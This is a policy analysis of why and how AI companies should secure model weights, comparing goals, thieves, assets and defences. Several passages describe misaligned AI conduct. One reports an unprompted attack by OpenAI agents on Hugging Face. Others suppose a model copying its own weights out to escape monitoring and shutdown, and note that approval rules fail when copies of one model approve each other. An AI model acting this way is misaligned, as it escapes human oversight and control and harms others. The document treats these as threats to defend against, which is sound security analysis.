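Habryka's objection to Greenblatt was more basic. He expects developers to have no real protection against states, because attackers have a large advantage over any system connected to the internet or accessible to thousands of employees. He said that stopping a state from stealing weights would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. If he is right, a leading developer cannot plan on secure weights and has to assume that its rival will soon have a copy of each new model. Any time to spare would then have to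 come from better hardware or an agreement.

Parrack reverses the argument and wants developers to slow down partly to give them time to improve their security. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close much or all of it overnight by stealing weights, copying methods or distilling models. The two arguments are compatible if the first slowdown comes early. A few months spent on security before models can do most AI research might protect a much more valuable lead afterwards, but Greenblatt's worry about timing still applies, because developers could not use those months to slow down later.

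### Spending the lead on safety

The lead-time case for securing weights also depends on the leader using its extra time to make its models safe. If the leader uses that time to move further ahead, secure weights do nothing for safety.

Amodei's essay is the most prominent promise to do so. He wrote it after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. He asks for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they used that time to advance alignment.

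When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so there was little to study. Today's models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He would use a slowdown for more disciplined operations, alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside models, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants stronger protection against model theft, so that slowing down does not let China overtake the United States. He accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

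That limit is tight, since most estimates put China well under a year behind. Developers who want an extra year or two could not get all of it from their lead, however well they guard their weights. To get the rest, they would need their rival to slow down too.

Some of that could happen without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese developers get much of their speed from following American ones closely, learning from their models and reusing their proven methods. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would go roughly six months without new American models to learn from. In tlevin's example, Y's speed does not depend on X's, which probably makes slowing down look riskier than it is. Secure weights matter here too, because holding a model back only slows a rival this way if the rival can't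 steal it in the meantime.

Others doubt that even two years would be enough. Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

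In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests that developers might have ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, or one to three years if the US government secured a lead for that purpose. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, and would aim to hand the work over quickly to AI systems, even if the result was rough. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* covers a developer with a lead of 1 to 12 months and warns that its plan does not ensure a high degree of safety. By these estimates, securing weights could give developers somewhat more time for safety work, but not enough to do it carefully.

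Some safety measures don't require a lead over rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. A country with ten times its rival's computing power would then have the equivalent of about 9.8 times. A developer can afford testing and reporting rules that add this little to its costs, even if a rival has just stolen its weights. A lead matters for measures that would slow a developer much more, such as shelving its best model for months or moving half its computing power to safety research.

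There is little evidence that developers have made such choices when they had a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and there seems to be no independent public record of how much lead it gave up or what it did with the time. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had got out of control. This shows that a leading company will pause after an accident, but it doesn't show that one will use a comfortable lead to prevent accidents.

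Delayed releases are even weaker evidence. ChinaTalk does not count them as slowing down, because a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public and uses it to help build the next model, so an outsider would think the company was holding back when it was speeding up.

Developers also face political pressure not to use their lead to slow down. President Trump opposes slowing down, and 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, his former AI adviser, saying that the American lead is so short that "every month counts". A safety advocate might agree that every month counts but want to use those months to slow down. Secure weights also don't protect a company from domestic competitors, who can overtake it without stealing anything. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on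 the rate of progress, which he says would partly need government support.

tlevin saw that the leader might misuse its time. If the public learned almost immediately that X had such a model, tlevin expected enormous pressure on X to spend its lead on safety and to share the benefits. The greater worry was an X that worked in secret and used its lead to grab power. Someone who thinks that misaligned AI is unlikely, but that a company or government might use AI to seize control, should probably prefer several competing projects to one with a secure lead.

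Amodei's first proposal would make a leader's promises easier to check. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and report on how it trains and tests its models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November. They could tell the American public whether a company was moving computing power to safety work. To reassure a rival like Y, they would also have to convince a foreign government that had not chosen them.

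## Keeping American AI ahead of China

China hawks want the weights secured so that the United States can keep its lead over China, rather than give up some of it to work on safety. They expect advanced AI to do much to determine which country is strongest militarily and economically. American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to build it first, and a rival that copies the file of weights gets the result for almost nothing.

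Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies that if China obtained a company's weights, it would be less like taking a blueprint and more like "stealing a finished AI product". Banks's office published the letter.

### From an essay to Congress

Aschenbrenner had made the argument two years earlier in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to decide military competition between states, and wanted the United States to guard the secrets behind it as closely as the plans for a new bomber. He wrote that the leading laboratories instead had the security of an ordinary start-up, and that unless they could protect their weights, "we're just building AGI for the CCP". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the CCP is the Chinese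 Communist Party.

Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just before AI systems began rapidly building better ones. He wanted companies to start preparing at once because defences against a state would take years to build. He also thought they would need the government's help, and he forecast a government-run project.

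In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner considered it more urgent to protect American AI companies' methods than their model weights. He estimated that having the methods was worth as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public record does not show whether he was right. He had expected American laboratories to be years ahead by then if they kept their secrets, but they are months ahead. Leaks could explain the difference, but so could distillation, published research and the work of Chinese engineers.

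The chapter also contains both of the safety advocates' arguments, including the danger of theft by terrorists and rogue states. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years might leave time for safety work, but one or two months would not. He added that good security would help contain a misaligned AI. Someone with no interest in American power could accept most of his advice.

Members of Congress who took up the argument in 2026 focused on China. On 16 April Khanna's committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published an investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), and held a hearing on the same subject. The investigation concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, chips and "model capabilities stolen from American AI labs".

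The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged using "steal" loosely, to cover conduct that exploits gaps in the law as well as conduct that is plainly illegal. Most of its eight findings concern chips and the machines that make them. The one about models concerns distillation, and includes Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The committee reported no theft of weights, and none of its recommendations would require developers to guard them better.

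Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, did argue for that at the hearing. In his written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he called weights in some respects a more acute vulnerability than trade secrets, because a thief can use them immediately, and wrote that current protections were "likely insufficient". He went further when Khanna questioned him, saying that the United States could not safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026).

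Banks and Grassley sent their letter two weeks later. They asked each company whether it believed it could robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to them, and how many of those were Chinese nationals. They also asked whether the company would tell the government if one of its own models tried to copy weights out. Safety advocates would recognise that worry, though the senators presented it as a threat to national security. They did not ask about terrorists or criminal gangs.

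### The engineer who copied Google's documents

Aschenbrenner, the House committee, Mahmood and the two senators all cite the case of Linwei Ding as evidence of espionage. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a networking card that helps the chips communicate. The department's list of what he took includes no model weights.

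While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it look like he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

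In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. Mahmood cited the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, which doesn't mention one.

In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned the months in which Ding copied the files. He did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, when he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The trade-secret convictions stand. In September,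 the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

The Trump administration continues to treat the case as a matter between countries. The Justice Department is appealing, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. One of the companies, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

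Ding's case is good evidence that one employee can take valuable AI technology and try to build a Chinese business on it, but weak evidence about state theft of weights. RAND puts an employee with access in OC3, two classes below a top-priority state operation. The cap on outgoing data that protects weights would not have stopped Ding, because he could have transferred a few thousand pages of documents in minutes even under the cap.

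Mahmood wrote that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal model weights. He cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and names none of the insiders. His testimony also says Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models by distillation, which they would have less reason to do if China regularly obtained the best models by theft. The two claims could both be true if Chinese intelligence kept stolen weights from the country's companies to avoid revealing the theft, but then the thefts would do little for China's AI industry.

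The national-lead case also makes it hard to decide whom to trust. Mahmood notes that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, and that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence. He treats these researchers as a security risk, but they are also part of the reason the United States is ahead, so a company that shut them out would damage the lead it was trying to protect. Witnesses and lawmakers at the same hearing warned that American immigration and research policies might already be holding back innovation (Quaggin, South China Morning Post, 2026).

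### What the lead is for

President Trump's version of the argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins", which doesn't specify what the winner gets. Others have named specific benefits, and the harm a theft would do depends on which benefit they have in mind.

Some want the United States to keep its lead in AI so that it has enough military superiority to deter or defeat China. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could be decisive. Mahmood fears that China would use a stolen model for weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, and says that Iran has already attacked American forces with weapons systems that use Chinese AI. A theft would do this kind of harm even if China never sold access to the stolen model. It might do more harm if nobody noticed, because American commanders would keep planning around an advantage they had lost.

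For those who mainly want economic gain, a stolen model matters once Chinese companies can sell it or use it to make better products. If a spy agency kept the weights for its own use, American developers would lose few sales. Distillation is the more immediate commercial threat because its purpose is to produce a competing model, which helps explain why the House committee devoted its finding on models to distillation.

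A lead can also help the United States set terms for other countries, and Fist and colleagues hope it will provide leverage in negotiations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said before Trump met Xi Jinping in May that the two countries might agree on cyber standards, because neither wants rogue actors to misuse AI. He expected any agreement to be limited, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. A lead provides little leverage if Chinese officials think they can steal the next model whenever they like, because they then have little reason to make concessions to get access to it or to slow it down.

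### Keeping the lead or spending it

The day after Amodei published his call to slow down, reporters asked Trump about it. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said there could be guardrails, but wrote a day later that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

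Sacks had already warned in June that too much regulation could erase the United States' lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If every month counts, as he says, a month spent testing a model for dangerous behaviour gives China time to catch up, whereas Amodei would call it a good use of the lead. Both men have reason to want the weights secured, because a theft uses up the lead without making anyone safer.

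Trump denies that there is much conflict. He said that winning would help address the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). A better argument for this view came up at the April hearing. Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, and Representative André Carson asked whether China would take the same precautions with a model as powerful. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, replied that China already makes its researchers report software flaws to the government before publishing them. If the Chinese government would use such a model more aggressively, an American lead makes other countries safer even if nobody slows down. But Carson's comparison assumes that American companies take precautions, and they are less likely to if Washington treats each delay as helping China.

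Despite his slogan, Sacks does not oppose every slowdown. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow down, he told them to go ahead and said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but he objected to their asking for government involvement. A voluntary pause by the leading companies would set the United States back as many months as a compulsory one, so concern for the American lead cannot explain why he accepts one and opposes the other. Distrust of regulation explains it better. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he suspects Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

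Protecting the lead may require regulation too. Mahmood wants Congress to let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large AI developer, including those that do no military work. Aschenbrenner explained that companies might not do enough by themselves, because a laboratory slowed 10 per cent by strong security would fall behind its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay. A hawk who agrees with him has to support at least one kind of federal rule that slows American AI.

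### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

Mahmood estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, which is within Sacks's range. Suppose China stole the best American model today and nothing else, and developers in both countries kept up their present pace. The gap between the two countries' best models would close at once, but Chinese developers would still be seven months behind in their ability to build one. They would need those seven months to match the stolen model on their own, and the gap would gradually reopen as American companies built better models.

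So a single theft gives China the latest model, but not the ability to produce the next one. The damage to the American lead would last much longer if the stolen model sped up Chinese research, or if the thief kept access and copied each new model as it appeared. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumes without giving evidence that China already downloads all American AI research and code every night.

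The same reasoning affects how much of a slowdown is justified for the sake of security. Aschenbrenner argued that keeping 90 per cent of America's speed was clearly better than letting China steal everything. But a 10 per cent slowdown means losing about 1.2 months of progress each year. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in a little under six years. That loss is easy to justify if it prevents an ongoing leak or the theft of a model that can automate research, but harder to justify for an ordinary model whose theft would set the United States back for only a few months. The actual loss could be much smaller, because Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent was only an illustration and Chinese developers who learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat too.

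The "hundreds of billions" figure in the argument also needs care, because much of that money pays for chips and data centres, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights.

### Whether better models make a stronger country

A lead in models gives a country power only if it uses the models on a large scale. The hawks' own evidence suggests that a theft would help China less than they fear. Mahmood cites an estimate that Google alone owns about five times as much AI computing power as all Chinese organisations combined. Even if both countries had the same model, American companies could run many more copies of it. Aschenbrenner answered that China might eventually build more computing capacity than the United States and might act with less caution, so equal models would be enough for it to win. His claim about computing capacity was a long-run forecast, and in 2026 the House committee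 still described China as unable to make advanced AI chips at the scale it wants.

Military power also depends on whether the armed forces adopt the technology. According to Mahmood, a senior Pentagon official has said that worries about insiders and tampering at AI companies hinder some military uses, and some leading American developers no longer sell to the Pentagon. He also cites research that China's military is trying hard to adopt AI. An army that uses a seven-month-old model well could have an advantage over one that has barely begun to use the newest. A hawk could reply that this is a reason to speed up adoption as well as to guard the weights, and better security might reassure the Pentagon. Still, a seven-month lead in developing models may give the United States a much smaller military advantage.

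Some critics doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that it may misrepresent China's actual priorities. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The House committee sees clear evidence of rivalry in Xi's call for an AI industry that China completely controls. His call shows that he wants independence from American suppliers, a more modest aim than dominating the world, but Mahmood also cites an American intelligence assessment that China hopes to dominate AI by 2030.

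When AI companies cite China to defend a policy, their self-interest is a weaker objection to weight security than to looser rules or military contracts. Those make the companies money, while strong security costs them money and slows their work. Aschenbrenner complained that most of them had refused even basic security measures.

### Guarding a model that is not dangerous

The national-lead case applies even to an American model that terrorists could not use. If a model that designed better batteries or ran factories more cheaply posed no risk of catastrophe, there would be no nonproliferation reason to protect it. A China hawk would still want it protected because it would be a finished product that American companies had paid for and Chinese companies could use. In the Ding case, the State Department imposed sanctions over the theft of the design of Google's networking card, even though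 nobody could use it to cause a disaster.

The argument stops applying once China has an equally good model, however dangerous the American one is. At the present gap, that takes about seven months. A hawk then has little reason to pay for guarding the older model, whereas a safety advocate would want to keep it from criminals and terrorists for as long as it could help them. The argument also gives no reason to protect Chinese models, and a hawk could count it as a success if American spies stole one.

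## Which attackers and which assets come first under each goal

A company with a limited security budget must decide which thieves to stop first and which files to guard most closely. A measure aimed at foreign spies may not stop an employee who wants to publish the model, and which of those two dangers takes priority depends on which of the three cases for weight security the company is acting on.

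### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals mostly want money, and a stolen frontier model is hard to profit from. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief who sold public access to the model could not match the developer's prices, because the developer has far more chips and spreads its costs over many more customers. If the stolen model were unreleased, he expects the developer would release its best model and win the customers back. A government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but he assumes only countries racing to build AGI would want them, and he doubts they would be worth much even to those countries.

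Criminals can also use a capable model without stealing it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a group that tries to run its attacks on other people's models, so that the owners get the bill and the group avoids bans from a provider. A gang that can do this has little reason to copy terabytes of data and buy the hardware to run them. Extortion might pay better, because an AI company might pay a great deal to keep its best model off the internet. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, mentions gangs that steal intellectual property or demand ransoms in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

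Terrorists would want a model to help with an attack. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, the same class as the best-known criminal gangs, while lone hackers belong in OC1 or OC2. Supporters of the nonproliferation case fear terrorists most for what they would do with a model, but terrorists are more likely to download a published copy than to steal one.

### Leakers and other insiders

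Some people would publish a model because they think AI should be open to everyone or that AI systems deserve to be free. An employee with such views needs no hacking skill, and RAND counts insiders in OC3 because of their access. Such a leak damages all three goals because terrorists, rival laboratories and the Chinese government can all download the model.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would design security to stop terrorists and ideological insiders rather than superpowers. They argue that publishing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction could be worse than losing it to a rival state. Banerjee worries most about states, which he considers the most capable and frightening attackers. But he thinks a state would probably not publish what it stole, because revealing the theft would hurt it diplomatically. Judged only by how many parties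 end up with the weights, Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument, because a state theft adds one holder while a public leak adds thousands.

RAND's study counted two leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, and both were of this open kind. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of the company's customers leaked its model. Nevo does not consider either leak the kind of theft the study was about, because neither company guarded its file very closely.

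Other insiders might act for money, under threat or out of resentment. Nevo illustrates the danger with 50 employees who can all copy the weights. If their boss is 98 per cent confident in each of them and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the file is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With ten such employees the chance falls to about 18 per cent, and with five to about 10 per cent. The 2 per cent doubt is only an assumption, and the lack of any known public leak by a frontier developer's own staff suggests that it is too high for leakers who publish. That record is much weaker evidence about employees who secretly pass a file to a foreign government.

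Some company policies have excluded many insiders from the attackers they aim to stop. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, noted that before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded employees who could request access to systems that process weights, along with about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's. AI Lab Watch argues that the employee exception also matters for outside attackers, since many of them can take over an employee's access.

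Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could destroy humanity. He said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" spies were already inside the companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, which reports no evidence for his figure. He wants mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners. China hawks prefer these measures too, though Coxon is best known for fearing AI itself.

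### Smaller states, Russia and China

A smaller state could want a stolen model for its weapons programme, for surveillance or for hacking its enemies. Nevo says that most countries can't manage anything beyond OC4 operations. Such a state is a serious concern for nonproliferation because it may have the trained scientists and laboratories that a terrorist group lacks. It matters much less to someone who wants to protect a lead, because a country without large data centres can't use the model to overtake anyone.

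Russia is far more capable. Nevo says Russia and China have many groups that carry out OC4 operations, and both could presumably attempt an OC5 operation if they wanted something badly enough. But Banerjee cites Russia as a state that lacks the chips to sell a stolen model profitably, and that shortage would also hold back its AI research. A theft would mainly strengthen Russia's spies and armed forces. A hawk who cares about American military power should worry about that, though it would not put Russia ahead in AI.

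For the lead-time and national-lead cases, China is by far the most important thief, because it has both the hacking ability to steal a model and the laboratories and data centres to build on it. Besides putting a stolen model to military and research uses, Chinese developers could use an unreleased American model to train smaller, cheaper ones that would undercut American companies, warns *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

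China might also sabotage an American laboratory without stealing anything. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, warns that rivals will have a growing incentive to sabotage each other once AI systems do much of AI research. If progress is fast enough by then, a developer that loses days or weeks to sabotage might never catch up. Hawks therefore have a reason to keep paying for security even after China has an equally good model and little left to steal. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, adds that other countries with strong hackers would still have reasons to attack.

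### The AI system itself

An AI system could also steal the weights. Banerjee includes a misaligned model that copies its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor, so it can act without restrictions. If it had enough hardware to run on, it could pursue its own aims and nobody could switch it off. RAND's classes describe human attackers. The closest fit is an insider in OC3, although a very capable model might have skills that few OC3 attackers have.

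Thiergart thinks developers should treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat. Many defences against disloyal employees would also help against a model, such as limiting how many accounts can reach the weights, requiring several approvals for sensitive actions and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave. But a company can't check a model's background or deter it with the threat of prison, and a rule that requires two approvals achieves little if both come from copies of the same model. Thiergart does not expect any design to contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

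In the letter from Senator Jim Banks's office, Banks and Grassley ask about reporting, not preventing, attempts by a model to copy out weights, pass sensitive information to China, or otherwise defy its operator in a way that threatens national security. That wording covers a model acting for itself as well as one acting for Beijing.

The table compares how much priority each thief would get under each of the three cases. The ratings are inferred from the aims of each case, since nobody seems to have surveyed its supporters.

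| Possible thief | RAND class | Nonproliferation case | Lead-time case | National-lead case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | OC1 to OC3 | High: they may misuse the model or sell it | Low, unless a rival buys it | Low, unless China buys it |
| Terrorists | Up to OC3 | High: they would use it to kill | Low | Low |
| Ideological leakers | OC3 if they are insiders | Highest: anyone can download the model | High: rivals can download it too | High: China can download it too |
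| Other insiders | OC3 | High | High if they serve a rival | High if they serve China |
| Smaller states | Up to OC4 | High: some have weapons programmes | Low | Low to medium |
| Russia | OC4, probably OC5 for a top priority | High | Low: it has too few chips to race | Medium: it is a military rival |
| China | OC4, probably OC5 for a top priority | Medium to high: one more holder, likely to keep the file secret | Highest | Highest |
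| The AI system | None; closest to an OC3 insider | High: nobody would control the copy | Highest: safety work exists to prevent this | Medium: harmful, but no direct gain for China |

These differences would matter little if every developer had reached SL5, because defences that stop a top-priority Chinese operation should also stop a criminal gang. But in May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few had begun some SL4 work. Reaching SL3 would achieve much of the nonproliferation goal for such a company, since it should keep out criminals, terrorists and most insiders. It would do far less for the hawks' goal, because the attacker they most want to stop is two classes higher.

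### One very secure laboratory or five fairly secure ones

An invented example shows how the goals can favour different plans. Five laboratories each hold a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing it to a thief. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

The government can afford either to cut the leading laboratory's risk to 1 per cent or to help all five laboratories and cut each one's risk to 5 per cent.

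| Plan | Chance that at least one of the five models is stolen | Chance that the best model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 41% | 10% |
| Secure the leading laboratory | 35% | 1% |
| Improve all five | 23% | 5% |

The second plan is better for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, because a terrorist could use any of the five. The first plan barely helps with this, since it leaves four laboratories as exposed as before. But if the only goal is to protect the best model, the first plan is better, because that model is one-fifth as likely to be stolen as under the second plan.

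The hawk's choice depends on how far ahead the best model is. Suppose two laboratories have models of nearly equal quality, so that China would gain about as much from either. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9 per cent, under the first plan and 1 − 0.95², or 9.8 per cent, under the second. With three such laboratories the figures are 20 and 14 per cent. Miles Brundage judged in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, in early 2025, that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. If that is still true, a hawk has good reason to worry about the second and third laboratories as well as the first.

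Real thefts would not be independent, since laboratories face the same attackers and share many suppliers. In the extreme case, an attacker able to rob one ordinary laboratory could rob them all. The chance of at least one theft would then be 10 per cent with no plan, still 10 per cent under the first plan and 5 per cent under the second. The two goals would still favour different plans. The example doesn't show whether the plans would cost the same, and nobody has published good figures for that.

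### Unreleased, released and older models

Under both arguments for protecting a lead, unreleased research models come first, because a thief could use one to speed up its own research. Banerjee gives the example of a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes AI research five times as fast. He thinks a model that doesn't help with research may be much less worth stealing.

AI Lab Watch agrees about the danger but expects a smaller effect. It estimates that a model that helps as much as making every employee ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because AI research depends more on computing power than on labour. It still argues that such models need SL5. The companies were planning for SL3 or SL4 when it reviewed their published policies, and preparing for SL5 probably takes at least two years.

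Companies may also be the only ones who know what these models can do. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about unreleased American models than U.S. leaders know, and calls for the government to study the models before somebody steals them.

A thief gains less by stealing a model already on sale than an unreleased one. Anyone can pay to use the released model, so stealing its weights mainly adds freedom from safeguards, monitoring and bans. The nonproliferation case is about preventing that freedom, so under it a dangerous model needs the same protection whether or not its developer has released it. The value of a stolen released model to a commercial rival is less clear. Banerjee's argument about prices suggests that a Chinese company could not easily sell it more cheaply than its American developer. The Cipher Brief's point about smaller, cheaper models is a partial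 answer, because a company with few chips could run those. But a company can also produce them by distilling a released model through an ordinary account, without stealing the weights.

The cases differ most over older models. When Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model appears, Nevo replied that it depends on what the defender fears. If the concern is competition between countries, newer models matter, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. His main concern is that someone will use a model to do something terrible, and the old model is no less dangerous because a better one exists elsewhere.

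Guarding an old model need not cost much. Once customers stop using it, the company can delete the spare copies and keep the last one offline. But the company may not do this, because its security team has moved on to the newest model and it no longer loses money if the old one leaks.

### Weights before secrets

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts that a company cannot protect everything against a capable state. He would concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models. These are enormous files, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, since even the company's researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. Algorithmic secrets are much smaller, more people need to know them, and employees take them along when they change jobs.

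He also argues that secrets matter less than they seem to. They are valuable only because they help someone train better weights or get more out of the weights they have, and both require computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. He thinks that who has the most capable weights is ultimately what matters. He still thinks some secrets deserve protection for a while, but would not build an industry-wide programme around them.

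Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that strong protection for secrets depends on dividing researchers into groups that know only their own part of the work. At the highest level, their benchmark includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. They expect such protection to interfere with research more than the equivalent protection for weights would, and say a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its secrets. Brundage warns that extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect, because AI research depends on open conversation.

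Secrets matter more in the national-lead case because China, unlike a terrorist group, has the engineers and hardware to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how far good methods can make up for missing chips. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests, although it reportedly trained them with about a tenth of the computing power. This was at least partly due to better methods, some of which DeepSeek developed itself, so China doesn't have to steal every idea.

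The past trend in efficiency gives a rough idea of what stolen secrets would be worth. If the computing power needed for a given result still halves every eight months, stealing all the leader's secrets would help a country whose methods are seven months behind as much as multiplying its computing power by about 1.8. At that pace, secrets would be worth a tenfold increase in computing power, as Aschenbrenner estimates, only if the leader's methods were a little over two years ahead. On these figures, stolen secrets would be worth much more to China if the American lead, now short, were to grow.

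Some secrets do matter for nonproliferation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for improving a model after its main training, or for getting better answers from it in use. Many are cheap and simple, and a small group could apply them to a model it had downloaded legally. But safety advocates might want every developer to have the methods that make models more reliable or easier to control, and a company that locks away all its methods would withhold those too.

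### Which defences each case would pay for

All three cases support measures that make the weights file hard for anyone to copy. The simplest is reducing the number of people with direct access. Brundage also asks for public and charitable money for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it. He says the versions available in early 2025 could not handle full-size models and had not been tested enough. His other priority is a set of free, well-documented designs that let a company's staff use and adjust a model without being able to take it. One such design could improve security at many companies.

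The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted made similar choices. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance and was also among the ten most cost-effective measures. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Their top priority, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, would better suit the two cases that focus on a rival government, because terrorists and people who leak on principle are much harder to deter.

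Aschenbrenner's worry that a company would fall behind if it alone paid for strong security applies to these measures too. AI Lab Watch adds that a company cannot easily prove to competitors how secure it is, so each has reason to suspect the others of doing too little. Independent audits would help with that, and none of the three cases gives a reason to oppose them.

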